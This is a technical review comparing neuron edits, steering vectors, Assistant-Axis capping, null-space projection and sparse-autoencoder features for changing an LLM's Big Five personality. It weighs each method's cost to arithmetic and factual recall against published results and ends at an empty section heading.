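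A weighted variant of DPN-LE multiplies each change by a weight wᵢ between 0.75 and 1, so hᵢ becomes hᵢ + γwᵢsᵢ. Neurons with larger effect sizes get larger weights. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, after weighted edits with γ = 0.8.

| Trait | GSM8K, high-trait | GSM8K, low-trait | TriviaQA, high-trait | TriviaQA, low-trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.1 | −5.3 |
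| Conscientiousness | −6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −5.5 |
| Extraversion | −4.2 | −17.9 | −8.4 | −6.6 |
| Neuroticism | −11.4 | −5.8 | −9.3 | −4.6 |
| Openness | −8.5 | −5.0 | −1.5 | −7.3 |
| Average | −7.1 | −5.9 | −4.0 | −5.9 |

Arithmetic scores fell much less than in the NPTI re-run. The average loss over all ten edits was 6.5 points, down from 28.4. For low openness, the loss was 5.0 points, down from 66.0. Low extraversion and high neuroticism still caused considerable losses.

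Factual recall improved much less. The average TriviaQA loss was 5.8 points under NPTI, 4.9 with the weighted variant and 7.2 with plain DPN-LE. Editing 97% fewer neurons therefore reduced the loss by about one point with the weighted variant, but increased it by more than one with plain DPN-LE. On HotpotQA, the weighted variant lowered F1 by 2.2 points on average, and NPTI by 1.9.

These results also weaken the idea that NPTI hurt arithmetic so much more than recall because a solution has several steps, each of which can fail. The weighted edits removed 7.4% of the model's TriviaQA score. If each step of a five-step solution were as fragile as recalling a fact, the model would have lost about 32% of its correct solutions, but it lost only 8.6%. The number of steps therefore can't be the whole reason for NPTI's arithmetic losses, and NPTI probably disturbed something in the calculation that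 DPN-LE mostly left alone.

The comparison also depends on which NPTI results are right. In the original study by Deng and colleagues, NPTI lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 1.8 points on average, which would make DPN-LE the more harmful method.

### The edits had different strengths

With γ at 0.8, DPN-LE had an average trait score of 8.02 and its weighted variant 7.84, compared with 9.43 for NPTI. An unedited model scores about 6 out of 10, so NPTI achieved 86% of the possible increase, and the two DPN-LE variants achieved about half.

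DPN-LE's headline trait score of 9.11 comes from different settings than the capability table, so the two results don't describe the same model. For the trait score, Zheng and colleagues chose γ separately for each trait and direction, with values from 0.8 to 1.5 (up to 1.7 for the weighted variant). Average fluency at these settings was 9.08, compared with 9.85 in the γ = 0.8 test and 9.86 for NPTI.

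One rough correction is to divide each loss by the number of points that the edit added to the trait score.

| Method | Trait score above 6 | GSM8K loss per trait point | TriviaQA loss per trait point |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPTI, re-run | 3.43 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| NPTI, original study | 3.43 | 0.5 | not tested |
| DPN-LE | 2.02 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| DPN-LE, weighted | 1.84 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

On this measure, DPN-LE still does better than the re-run in arithmetic but reduces recall more than NPTI does. The correction assumes that damage grows in proportion to the trait score. Fluency collapses quickly at high strengths, so damage probably grows faster than the trait score, and the table would then make the weaker edits look better than they are. The re-run's trait scores are also unknown.

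Three edits can be compared without correction. Plain DPN-LE used a γ of 0.8 in its headline results for high openness, high extraversion and high neuroticism, so the capability table reports the effects of those exact edits. They lowered GSM8K by 13.5 points on average, compared with 19.9 for the same three edits in the NPTI re-run. On TriviaQA, the losses were 9.4 points for DPN-LE and 6.1 for NPTI. At its headline strength, DPN-LE therefore preserved arithmetic modestly better than NPTI but recall less well. Three edits are few, but they are the closest to a like-for-like comparison in the published results.

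DPN-LE also seems to control personality less precisely. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues tried to match the questionnaire answers of 300 real people. The total error was 6.64 for DPN-LE's weighted variant and 3.50 for NPTI. However, NPTI had an advantage because, unlike DPN-LE, it used each person's answers to a shorter questionnaire.

### The weighted variant is mostly a weaker edit

Zheng and colleagues write that weighting makes DPN-LE more robust, because fluency falls less as γ rises. A simpler explanation is that the weights shrink the edit. If they are spread evenly between 0.75 and 1, their average is 0.875, so a weighted edit at γ = 0.8 is about as strong as a plain edit at 0.7. The table compares the weighted variant's measured scores with plain DPN-LE's scores at 87.5% of the same γ, which I estimated by linear interpolation between the published values.

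| γ of the weighted edit | Weighted: trait, fluency | Plain at 0.875γ: trait, fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.84, 9.89 | 7.79, 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.33, 9.63 | 8.23, 9.66 |
| 1.2 | 8.68, 8.84 | 8.66, 9.04 |
| 1.5 | 8.66, 6.58 | 8.72, 7.14 |

The two columns are very close, and at the highest strengths the plain edit is slightly more fluent. Giving more weight to neurons with large effect sizes therefore had no visible benefit over simply reducing γ. The smaller average capability losses probably also come from the lower γ. Low extraversion is an exception that I don't have a good explanation for. There, the weighted edit lowered GSM8K by 17.9 points and the stronger plain edit by only 13.2.

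### Does the number of neurons matter?

To study the effect of number alone, Zheng and colleagues kept γ at 1.0 and changed the share of neurons they selected.

| Share of each layer | Neurons per layer | Average trait score | Average fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 72 | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 143 | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | 287 | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | 430 | 8.68 | 7.78 |

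They conclude that a small set of highly trait-specific neurons works better than a larger, less specific one. But with γ fixed, each additional neuron also makes the total edit larger. A fair test would lower γ as the number of neurons rises, so that every edit reaches the same trait score.

The published tables allow an approximate version of this test. For agreeableness, editing 3% of neurons gave a trait score of 9.00 and a fluency of 9.42. Editing 0.5% reaches the same trait score at a γ of about 1.3, where fluency is about 9.3. For conscientiousness, the 3% edit scored 8.62 with a fluency of 9.11, and the 0.5% edit at γ = 1.2 scored 8.61 with a fluency of 9.00. The 3% edit was also a little more fluent for openness, but it was clearly less fluent for neuroticism, at 8.45 against about 9.5. The comparison isn't possible for extraversion, because the 3% edit was so strong that the trait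 score had already started to fall.

Editing fewer than 0.5% of neurons didn't help either. The 0.1% edit had an average fluency of 9.90 at a trait score of 7.55, and the 0.5% edit would have a fluency of about 9.94 at the same score. Editing fewer neurons therefore gave no consistent benefit at equal trait strength. This makes sense if the damage depends mainly on the total vector that the edit adds to the residual stream, because large changes to a few neurons can add as long a vector as small changes to many.

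Zheng and colleagues measured only personality and fluency in this test. They did not run GSM8K or TriviaQA with different numbers of neurons, so no published result isolates how that number affects knowledge. DPN-LE also differs from NPTI in that it doesn't silence the opposing neurons, changes activations after the gate instead of at it, and leaves the first 12 layers alone. Any of these differences could explain the smaller arithmetic losses.

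### Editing only part of a neuron's range

If a neuron serves two functions at different levels of activation, an edit could in principle change one level and leave the other alone. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes such a method, called NeuronLens. The paper's "neurons" are individual coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of the feed-forward network, so I'll call them coordinates.

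For a concept such as sports news, NeuronLens records each coordinate on many sports articles and calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ. The values for one concept usually follow a roughly normal distribution, so nearly 99% of them fall in the band

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ].

NeuronLens erases the concept by setting a coordinate to zero only when its value is inside the band. The experiments applied this in the second-to-last layer, to the 50% of coordinates in GPT-2 and the 30% in Llama-3.2-3B with the largest average activations for the concept. The models sorted texts into categories. A perfect edit would make a model fail on the target category without changing its accuracy on the others. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

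| Model and categories | Whole coordinate: target | Whole coordinate: others | Band only: target | Band only: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, 6 emotions | −73.5 | −10.3 | −73.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2, 14 encyclopedia categories | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, 4 news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, 6 emotions | −79.5 | −69.6 | −79.7 | −59.4 |
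| Llama, 14 encyclopedia categories | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

Bands reduced the side effects in every row without making the erasure much less effective. The remaining damage was small in GPT-2, which had been fine-tuned on these tasks. Llama, which was only given a few examples in its prompt, still lost 48 to 66 points on categories the edit was meant to spare.

The experiments also included gentler edits, which shrink a value instead of setting it to zero. An adaptive version shrinks values most at the centre of the band and least at its edges. The table shows Llama's average results on the 14 encyclopedia categories and the increase in its perplexity on Wikipedia text from a baseline of 7.0.

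| Edit | Target category | Other categories | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero, whole coordinate | −99 | −91 | +5.2 |
| Set to zero, band only | −99 | −66 | +0.9 |
| Shrink, whole coordinate | −71 | −32 | +3.2 |
| Shrink, band only | −70 | −23 | +0.7 |
| Shrink adaptively, band only | −69 | −19 | +0.5 |

A gentler edit helped the other categories more than a band did, although it also erased less of the target. The band mattered more for Wikipedia text, probably because the bands came from the last token of a sorting prompt, where the model was about to name a category. Most tokens in an encyclopedia article appear in quite different contexts, so many of their values probably fell outside the bands.

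This is encouraging for personality edits, where sparing arithmetic matters more than sparing the opposite trait. The MMLU results add little evidence, because accuracy barely changed even when the edit zeroed whole coordinates. The changes in accuracy are also multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that the test had only about 200 questions.

### Why bands may not work for personality

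A band of a neuron's activation range can separate two kinds of text only if the neuron's activations on them are far apart. We can calculate how far apart they must be if we assume that both sets of activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Distance between the two means | Share of the other text's activations inside the band |
|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 96% |
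| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

The top row shows the threshold at which DPN-LE accepts a trait neuron. For such a neuron, a band drawn around the anxious activations would also contain 96% of the calm ones. A narrower band, one standard deviation on each side of the anxious mean, would contain 68% of the anxious activations and still include 54% of the calm ones.

Emotions are the closest thing to personality in the NeuronLens experiments, and their bands overlapped the most. In Llama, the bands of two emotions on the same coordinate overlapped by more than half in 76% of comparisons, and by less than a quarter in only 4%. Editing bands worked better for more specific concepts. Erasing the pronoun "they" by editing whole coordinates lowered accuracy by 50 points on "they" and 40 on other pronouns, while editing bands lowered it by 61 and 9. Unlike a pronoun, which is one word at one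 position, an anxious tone is spread over a whole reply.

How selective band edits are also depends on the layer. On the emotion task, band edits in GPT-2's last layer lowered accuracy on other emotions by an average of 4.5 points. In layer 6 of 12, they lowered it by about 38 points, as much as they lowered accuracy on the target emotion. When Deng and colleagues compared layers, personality edits had the most effect in the middle layers, so band edits for personality would have to target the layers where such edits seem least selective.

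A more basic difficulty is that NeuronLens removes concepts, while most personality edits add one. An edit that stops a model from sounding anxious can be limited to activations in a neuron's anxious band, but an edit that makes a calm model anxious has to act while the neuron is still in its calm band. Arithmetic solutions are normally written in a calm tone, so the neuron would often be in its calm band during a calculation, and the edit would apply there too. Bands could therefore be more useful for suppressing a trait than for inducing one.

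Many trait neurons may have distinctive activations during arithmetic, far from both persona bands. Recording DPN-LE's 1,424 neurons on GSM8K solutions would show how many do. The recordings would have to come from the actual hidden units, because gated neurons are often close to zero and may not follow the bell-shaped distributions that NeuronLens found in the residual stream.

### Neuron masks for updating facts

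Making many factual updates in a row can also damage a model's other abilities. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents NMKE, a method that reduces this damage by limiting each update to the weights of selected neurons.

NMKE scores neurons by what they contribute to an answer. Let x be the residual stream, aᵢvᵢ the vector that neuron i adds to it, and y the correct next token. For each prompt, the score is the increase in the log probability of y when the neuron's contribution is amplified by a factor λ:

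Iᵢ = log p(y | x + λaᵢvᵢ) − log p(y | x).

NMKE classifies neurons with positive scores on many prompts as "knowledge-general" and neurons with a very high score on at least one prompt as "knowledge-specific". The size of each group varies from one update to the next, depending on how evenly the scores are distributed. NMKE then calculates a weight update with AlphaEdit and applies it only to neurons in either group.

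NMKE still edits many neurons, typically 6,072 to 7,320 of the 14,336 (42% to 51%) in each layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct that it changes. Even so, it did much better than AlphaEdit over a long series of updates. After 2,000 updates, made one fact at a time, NMKE's success rate was 94% and AlphaEdit's was 32%. After 3,000 updates, the model edited with NMKE still solved 64% of GSM8K problems, while the model edited with AlphaEdit solved none.

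NMKE's advantage appears only after many updates. After 100 updates, AlphaEdit succeeded slightly more often than NMKE (99% against 95%), and both methods preserved unrelated facts equally well. A personality edit is a single change that doesn't accumulate in the weights, so most of NMKE's benefit may not carry over. Scoring neurons on knowledge tasks is more relevant to personality editing.

### Neurons that a trait edit should avoid

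Liu and colleagues also disabled small groups of neurons in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Disabling the top 10 knowledge-general neurons cut accuracy on college biology questions from 37.5% to 4.2%, and disabling the top 50 cut it to 0.7%. Disabling the same numbers of biology-specific neurons lowered accuracy much less, by about 2 and 6 points.

The "knowledge-general" neurons seem to be necessary for producing any answer at all, so their name is misleading here. With them disabled, the model produced brackets, stop words and corrupted symbols. A model that had only lost its knowledge of biology should still score about 25% by guessing, because the questions had four options. The routing neurons that can dominate an unfiltered list of knowledge neurons are similar.

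A trait edit should still avoid these neurons. If ten neurons can do this much damage, a few bad choices could make even a selection of 1,424 harmful. DPN-LE favours neurons with large activation differences, so it could easily pick some of them. The knowledge-general neurons in LLaMA-3-8B were most concentrated in the top layers, especially the last one, which DPN-LE also edits. Leaving out the last few layers would be easy to test, and the middle layers seem to have more influence on personality.

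NMKE's mask selects knowledge-general neurons for editing along with knowledge-specific ones. When Liu and colleagues edited only the knowledge-general neurons, the model retained unrelated facts and coding ability better than with their other selection rules. Disabling a neuron can therefore badly damage the model even though small changes to its output weights are safe. A DPN-LE edit, which shifts an activation by a fraction of its usual variation, falls between these two, so excluding general neurons from a trait edit might help a lot or very little.

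### Adding a knowledge test to DPN-LE

Zheng and colleagues propose that future selection methods identify and exclude neurons closely related to reasoning. NMKE's score would be a natural starting point, but it would need to be changed because it works by amplifying what a neuron already contributes. A neuron that is silent during arithmetic would score zero and be treated as safe to edit, even though what DPN-LE adds to that neuron can still disturb the calculation.

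The score should therefore measure the planned change. For a high-trait edit, the cost of including neuron i would be

cᵢ = log p(y | x) − log p(y | x + γsᵢvᵢ),

averaged over the tokens of correct arithmetic solutions and factual answers. For a low-trait edit, the plus sign becomes a minus. A positive cost means that the planned change makes the right token less likely. Calculating this separately for every neuron would be slow, but a gradient gives a good approximation for small changes. If g is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the residual stream at the neuron's layer, then

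cᵢ ≈ −γsᵢ(g · vᵢ),

and one backward pass through the model provides g for every layer.

Researchers could then drop the neurons whose editing harms knowledge most, replace them with the next candidates on DPN-LE's list, and adjust γ until the trait score returns to its earlier value. As a control, they should drop the same number of neurons at random, matched for the size of sᵢ. They would also need to score the neurons and test the edited model on different questions, so that the filter isn't fitted to the test. If GSM8K and TriviaQA scores recover more than they do in the control, the choice of neurons matters, and a knowledge test can detect something that DPN-LE's present filters miss.

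The filter could also fail if editing some neurons badly damages arithmetic because they express the trait in the middle of a calculation. Leaving them out of the edit would protect arithmetic but weaken the personality, and raising γ to compensate would bring the damage back through the remaining neurons. No selection of neurons would then be enough, and the edit would have to switch off during calculations.

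## Do directions or learned features separate personality from knowledge better?

Steering vectors and learned features can change a model's personality without anyone choosing neurons, but no published study seems to have compared them with neuron edits at equal trait strength and then tested arithmetic or factual recall. Features separate one group of facts from another better than neurons do. However, steering personality with single features moved traits no further on average than prompting did. Null-space projection protects knowledge more directly. It removes the part of an edit that acts on a chosen sample of inputs, so it protects only what that sample covers.

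### A neuron edit already adds a direction

Because of superposition, a trait probably corresponds to a direction across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features. If so, a method that selects whole neurons will include parts of other features and miss parts of the trait.

In practice, DPN-LE's neuron edits are similar to steering along a direction. In each edited layer, both add a fixed vector to the residual stream at every token. But the 72 or so neurons that DPN-LE edits in a layer can produce vectors in at most 72 of the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-3-8B's residual stream. A steering vector can point in any direction, including one that strengthens the trait and barely affects arithmetic. The usual method of computing a steering vector doesn't search for such a direction, though, because it uses only text about the trait.

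### How steering vectors work

1. The model answers the same questions under high-trait and low-trait instructions.
2. Researchers average the residual stream h at one layer over each group of answers and subtract: r = (mean for high-trait answers) − (mean for low-trait answers).
3. While the model writes, they replace h with h + αr. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

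Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this recipe in 2025 under the name "persona vectors". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their pipeline needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the resulting vector to monitor or change the trait, for example when fine-tuning has accidentally shifted a model's character. Later work extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and combined them. Using a separate vector for each end allows for the possibility that sounding introverted is not simply the opposite of sounding extraverted.

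A steering vector r can still interfere with knowledge. Suppose later layers detect a fact by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a direction k. Adding αr changes the result by α(r · k). For two random directions of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, the dot product is typically only about 1/64. It can be larger for r, because r contains every consistent difference between the two sets of answers, such as exclamation marks, hedging or a preference for certain topics. Averaging over more questions removes accidental differences but not these consistent ones.

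Steering also changes the activations of neurons that no one chose to edit. Every neuron in a later layer takes dot products of its gate and input vectors with the residual stream, so adding a steering vector αr shifts the activation of any neuron whose vectors overlap with r. This can include neurons used for both a trait and arithmetic.

### Big Five directions from regression

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions that follow a trait's whole scale instead of contrasting its two ends. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger, with a short explanation for every answer. This gave them trait scores and character descriptions. The model then answered ten general questions in line with each description while they recorded its activations.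 For each trait and layer, they fitted

s = w · a + b,

where s is a trait score, a is the average activation for characters with that score, and w is the trait direction.

The directions for different traits were nearly perpendicular, and for each trait they cleanly separated positive from negative adjectives that had not been used in the fitting. They were less successful for steering. In one test, where the model had to choose five of ten statements about extraversion, the best direction moved its choices steadily from introverted to extraverted as α rose. But steering had no effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character. It also seemed to change little in open answers, such as a description of a difficult decision. Above a strength of 0.4 in either direction, the model wrote gibberish.

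One reason may be that a direction can predict a trait well without having much influence on what the model writes. There was also little data to fit. Ten questionnaire items with five options each allow only 41 different totals, so after averaging there were few points from which to fit a vector with thousands of components. Many vectors would fit those points equally well, though the adjective test suggests that the fitted ones contain real information about the traits.

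The results provide little evidence about how the edits affect knowledge. The factual questions included naming the primary colours, which is too easy to reveal a loss. An edit that the context can override might spare arithmetic only because it has very little effect during arithmetic tasks.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied a more general direction, which measures how far a chat model is from its usual helpful character. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions and collected 1,200 answers. A judge model identified the answers that fully adopted the role, and the average activation over these answers became the role's vector. The Assistant Axis is

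a = (average activation of the model as itself) − (average of the role vectors).

In all three models, the axis was close to the main direction along which the roles differed. The ordinary assistant was near one end of that direction, beside evaluators and consultants, while bards and ghosts were towards the other. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits instead of roles, the main direction ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter.

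This may help to explain why making a model careless or neurotic has tended to cost more arithmetic than making it diligent or calm. If the steering vector for carelessness also points away from the assistant, it weakens the character that developers trained to complete tasks. Researchers could test this by scaling the axis to length 1 and subtracting its share from the trait vector:

r′ = r − (r · a)a.

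They would then raise α until the trait score returned to its earlier level, and rerun GSM8K. If accuracy improved, part of the original loss would have come from leaving the assistant's usual mode. If it didn't, the loss would have come from something else in the trait vector.

Lu and colleagues' own intervention keeps the model near its default. "Activation capping" sets a floor τ for the projection h · a and changes h only when the projection falls below it:

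h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · a) a.

With a floor of 4, a projection of 3 rises to 4 and a projection of 6 stays the same. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections in a calibration set. They report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies "without degrading capabilities". That is plausible, because they also found that coding and other bounded tasks keep a model in its default character, so the cap would rarely act during a calculation.

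Capping would work badly for adding a trait. A minimum level of extraversion would add the most where the model is least extraverted, probably including when it solves arithmetic problems. Capping seems able to spare knowledge because it maintains the model's existing personality, whereas most personality edits change it.

Even when the cap is used as intended, its floor has to suit the text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B. The default state in English was above the floor calibrated on English, but the default states in the other 30 languages were all below it, so the cap would alter ordinary replies in those languages. A floor calibrated on conversation could be similarly unsuitable for unusual mathematical notation, so any harm to arithmetic needs to be measured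 separately.

### Null-space projection for weights

We can require an edit to preserve knowledge, as AlphaEdit does when editing facts. As before, let the columns of W be the neurons' output vectors. Let each column of K₀ hold the neuron activations for one protected input. The layer's output for the protected inputs is then WK₀. AlphaEdit keeps this output unchanged by choosing an update D to W for which DK₀ = 0.

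1. Calculate K₀K₀ᵀ and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the protected inputs use that direction.
2. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are close to zero, as the columns of a matrix U₀.
3. Form the projection P = U₀U₀ᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P keeps its part along these unused directions and removes the rest.
4. Replace the planned update D with DP.

Since PK₀ is almost zero, (W + DP)K₀ is almost equal to WK₀. The unused directions form the "null space" of the protected inputs, which gives the method its name.

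In tests by Liu and colleagues, AlphaEdit worked well for a small number of updates and broke down only over a long series. This is encouraging for a single personality edit, but changing a fact is very different from changing a whole manner of writing.

### Null-space projection for activations

Projecting a steering vector controls which directions the edit changes. But the vector is the same for every input, so the edit still applies at every token.

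In the earlier two-neuron example, one combined edit left the arithmetic fact unchanged but lowered the place name as much as it raised anxious tone. For the same gain in anxious tone, raising neuron 1 alone did half as much damage to the place name. In a real layer, the displaced effect can spread far more widely, but testing only the protected tasks wouldn't show where it went.

Researchers also have to decide which directions to protect. One option is the gradient g of the log probability of the correct next token. The knowledge test proposed for DPN-LE also uses this gradient. A small edit αr changes the log probability by about α(g · r). If r is perpendicular to the gradients for many arithmetic and factual answers, a small enough edit barely changes the log probabilities of those answers. Large edits can still do damage, because gradients change as activations move.

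AlphaSteer, a method for making models refuse harmful requests, uses the projection to decide when the edit applies. Its edit depends on the current activation:

h′ = h + λMPh.

P removes everything in the directions used by protected inputs, so for those inputs Ph is close to zero and the model runs almost unedited. The matrix M is fitted so that MPh is close to the desired steering vector on the inputs that should change. For personality, the protected inputs would be calculations and factual answers, and the inputs to change would be conversations. This method comes closest to an edit that has no effect during arithmetic.

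### What the projection has to assume

The method needs directions that the protected text doesn't use, but any large and varied set of inputs will use every direction at least slightly, so the method has to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Protecting more text leaves less room for the trait. If we protected 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly oriented trait vector would keep about 27% of its squared length. Restoring its full effect along the original direction would require an edit almost twice as long as the original, and longer edits are generally more disruptive because of the rescaling before each layer. Real trait vectors may lose more than random ones if conversation and calculation use many of the same directions.

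Yoo and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis in another language had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 with the English one, an angle of about 42 degrees. They then steered against the assistant in nine languages, with a prompt that asked the model to play a harmful character. Each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. A direction can therefore turn by about 42 degrees and keep most of its effect, at least for this behaviour. This is somewhat encouraging, because projecting out about 45% of the dimensions would turn a random vector by a similar angle.

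AlphaSteer's version also works only if conversations differ enough from protected inputs. Suppose only 5% of a conversational activation's length lies in the unused directions. M must then amplify that small part 20-fold. If an unfamiliar arithmetic problem has 1% of its length in the same directions, it receives a fifth of the personality edit. To prevent this, the protected sample would have to include arithmetic in many formats, as well as arithmetic during a friendly chat.

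Finally, projection can't separate a persona from the errors the persona itself causes, such as an anxious model's habit of abandoning correct answers. If projection keeps the model's reasoning unchanged, it also keeps the anxiety out of that reasoning, so researchers need to decide whether they want a model that is anxious while it calculates.

### Steering with one learned feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features that superposition has spread across neurons. It first converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds h from them:

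f = σ(Eh + b), h ≈ Df + c.

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and σ sets weak activations to zero. Column i of D is the direction that feature i contributes. Training penalises total feature activity and errors in the rebuilt vector. Researchers can train an SAE on almost any part of a model, including neuron activations and the residual stream (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

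In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used SAEs to steer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. For each Big Five trait, they generated 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation but opposite reactions to it. They looked for features that were active much more often for one reaction than for the other. They then steered the model with each candidate feature and checked whether its answers changed as expected.

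That check was essential. Three psychologists accepted only 138 of 723 candidate features. One rejected feature was active in 88% of the conscientious reactions and 10% of the careless ones, yet steering with it hardly changed the model's replies. NPTI and DPN-LE don't include this check for their neurons.

To steer with feature i, Zhang, Wang and Su added

α × mᵢ × Dᵢ

to the residual stream, where Dᵢ is the feature's direction and mᵢ is its highest activation during SAE training. They used α = 5 to strengthen a trait and −5 to weaken it. They compared this with a mean-difference steering vector at the same layer and with a personality prompt. The model answered a multiple-choice personality test called TRAIT. In the table, "shift" is the gap in percentage points between the high-trait and low-trait versions, based on how often each chose the high-trait answer. "Valid" is the average share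 of usable answers.

| Trait | One feature: shift | Valid | Mean difference: shift | Valid | Prompt: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 15.7 | 97% | 38.5 | 99% | 14.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.5 | 97% | −4.8 | 87% | 3.9 |
| Extraversion | 26.4 | 98% | 15.2 | 89% | 35.8 |
| Neuroticism | 34.0 | 95% | 80.2 | 21% | 9.5 |
| Openness | 2.7 | 95% | 26.2 | 95% | 21.3 |
| Average | 17.2 | 96% | 31.1 | 78% | 17.1 |

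Single features were more reliable than mean-difference vectors. Each feature moved its trait in the right direction. The mean-difference vector for conscientiousness lowered the trait whether it was added or subtracted, and the one for neuroticism made the model keep repeating that it was "stuck in this situation". The unedited model gave valid answers 96% of the time.

But the mean-difference vector was clearly better for agreeableness and openness, moving each trait much further with at least as many valid answers. On average, the prompt moved the traits as far as the features did. The comparison also favours features, because Zhang, Wang and Su chose each layer for its feature and applied the mean-difference vector there at a fixed strength of ±2. A weaker neuroticism vector might still have moved the trait while keeping the answers coherent.

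These figures show that the model still works after the edit, but they can't rule out a sizeable loss in arithmetic, because a valid answer on TRAIT only requires the model to choose an option.

SAE features are also unlikely to give much protection, because the steering formula doesn't use their selectivity. A feature can be very selective about the text that activates it, but the formula adds Dᵢ at every token, whether or not the feature would normally be active. At α = 5, it adds five times the feature's highest recorded activation. Any protection for arithmetic must therefore come from Dᵢ having little overlap with the directions that arithmetic needs, as with a mean-difference vector.

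### Side effects of feature steering

Zhang, Wang and Su also tested the steered models' social skills. Raising neuroticism lowered the score for managing responsibilities from 57% to 43% and for processing information from 47% to 36%. Raising extraversion lowered the score for pursuing goals from 39% to 29%. They point out that people with these traits have similar weaknesses. If so, the drops are part of the personality, and using a feature that isolates the trait better won't prevent them.

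Some of the changes are probably noise. The scores for organisational skill are all multiples of one eleventh, which suggests the test had only 11 questions. Zhang, Wang and Su also say that anger management and ethical competence improved after agreeableness steering, but both scores were identical to the unedited model's and differed only from the disagreeable version's.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, worked with the same model but combined many features per trait, raising some and lowering others. They searched for the numbers and strengths of features that maximised

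trait score − 0.5 × (relative loss on MMLU).

This is one of the few personality methods that account for knowledge in their settings from the start, but the penalty for losing knowledge is mild. The trait score is a cosine similarity between the generated text and examples of the trait, and losing a tenth of the model's MMLU accuracy is penalized no more than a 0.05 drop in similarity. The plots show the combined objective, so they don't show how much knowledge the model lost with each edit.

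For every trait, the objective rose with edit strength to a peak, then fell steeply as the text became incoherent. Extraversion needed the fewest features, with nine raised and four lowered. Openness needed 25 raised features, the most the initial search allowed, so a larger set might have worked better.

Courtis and Hu then had language models and people compare steered texts with unsteered ones. A trial counted as a success if the judges identified the steered text more than 80% of the time. For conscientiousness, 94% of trials with language models as judges and 98% of trials with people succeeded. For openness, the figures were 50% and 30%. Single features also had their weakest effect on openness, although the mean-difference vector moved that trait by 26 points in the same model. The model can evidently become more or less open, so the weak results may come from how these SAEs divide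 the trait into features.

*Mind the Performance Gap* found stronger evidence of harm when feature steering made MMLU accuracy collapse. Steering features can therefore damage knowledge as severely as the worst neuron edits.

### Erasing facts with features or neurons

The case for features is stronger for facts. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared features and neurons in the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Setting the features most active for a fact to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, compared with about 45% for knowledge neurons. Those features came from the residual stream after the feed-forward layer, which carries information from the whole model up to that point. Features of the neuron activations themselves are a fairer comparison, and setting them to zero still lowered the probability by 73% to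 78%.

They also tested how selectively features and neurons associated with five kinds of fact responded to those facts. They ran the models on sets of 2,591 facts, varying the share that belonged to the five kinds. The features were nearly inactive when the share was zero and became more active as it rose. The neurons were already active at zero and changed much less. Repeating this test with persona text and arithmetic problems would show whether trait features are just as selective.

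Chen, Cao and colleagues turned the result into an editing method, FeatureErase. They first trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, with six phrasings of each question. To erase a fact, FeatureErase finds the features linked to that fact, uses the SAE to identify the neurons each feature involves most, and sets selected output weights of those neurons to zero. The neuron-based method sets all the output weights of each knowledge neuron to zero. The table shows approximate results for the two models.

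| Result after erasure | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to give the private fact | 80% | 65% |
| Fails when the question is rephrased | 70% | 25% |
| Still answers unrelated questions | 70% | 20% |

Perplexity also changed only about a third as much with features. FeatureErase was therefore better at both removing the target and preserving everything else, and a personality edit needs to do both.

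However, FeatureErase differs from the neuron-based method not only in starting from features but also in removing individual weights instead of whole neurons. Testing a neuron-based method that zeroed the same number of individual weights would show how much of the advantage comes from the features. Erasing is also easier than adding a trait. FeatureErase requires SAEs trained on feed-forward layers, so it wouldn't work with the residual stream features that Zhang, Wang and Su used for personality.

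### Neurons, directions and features side by side

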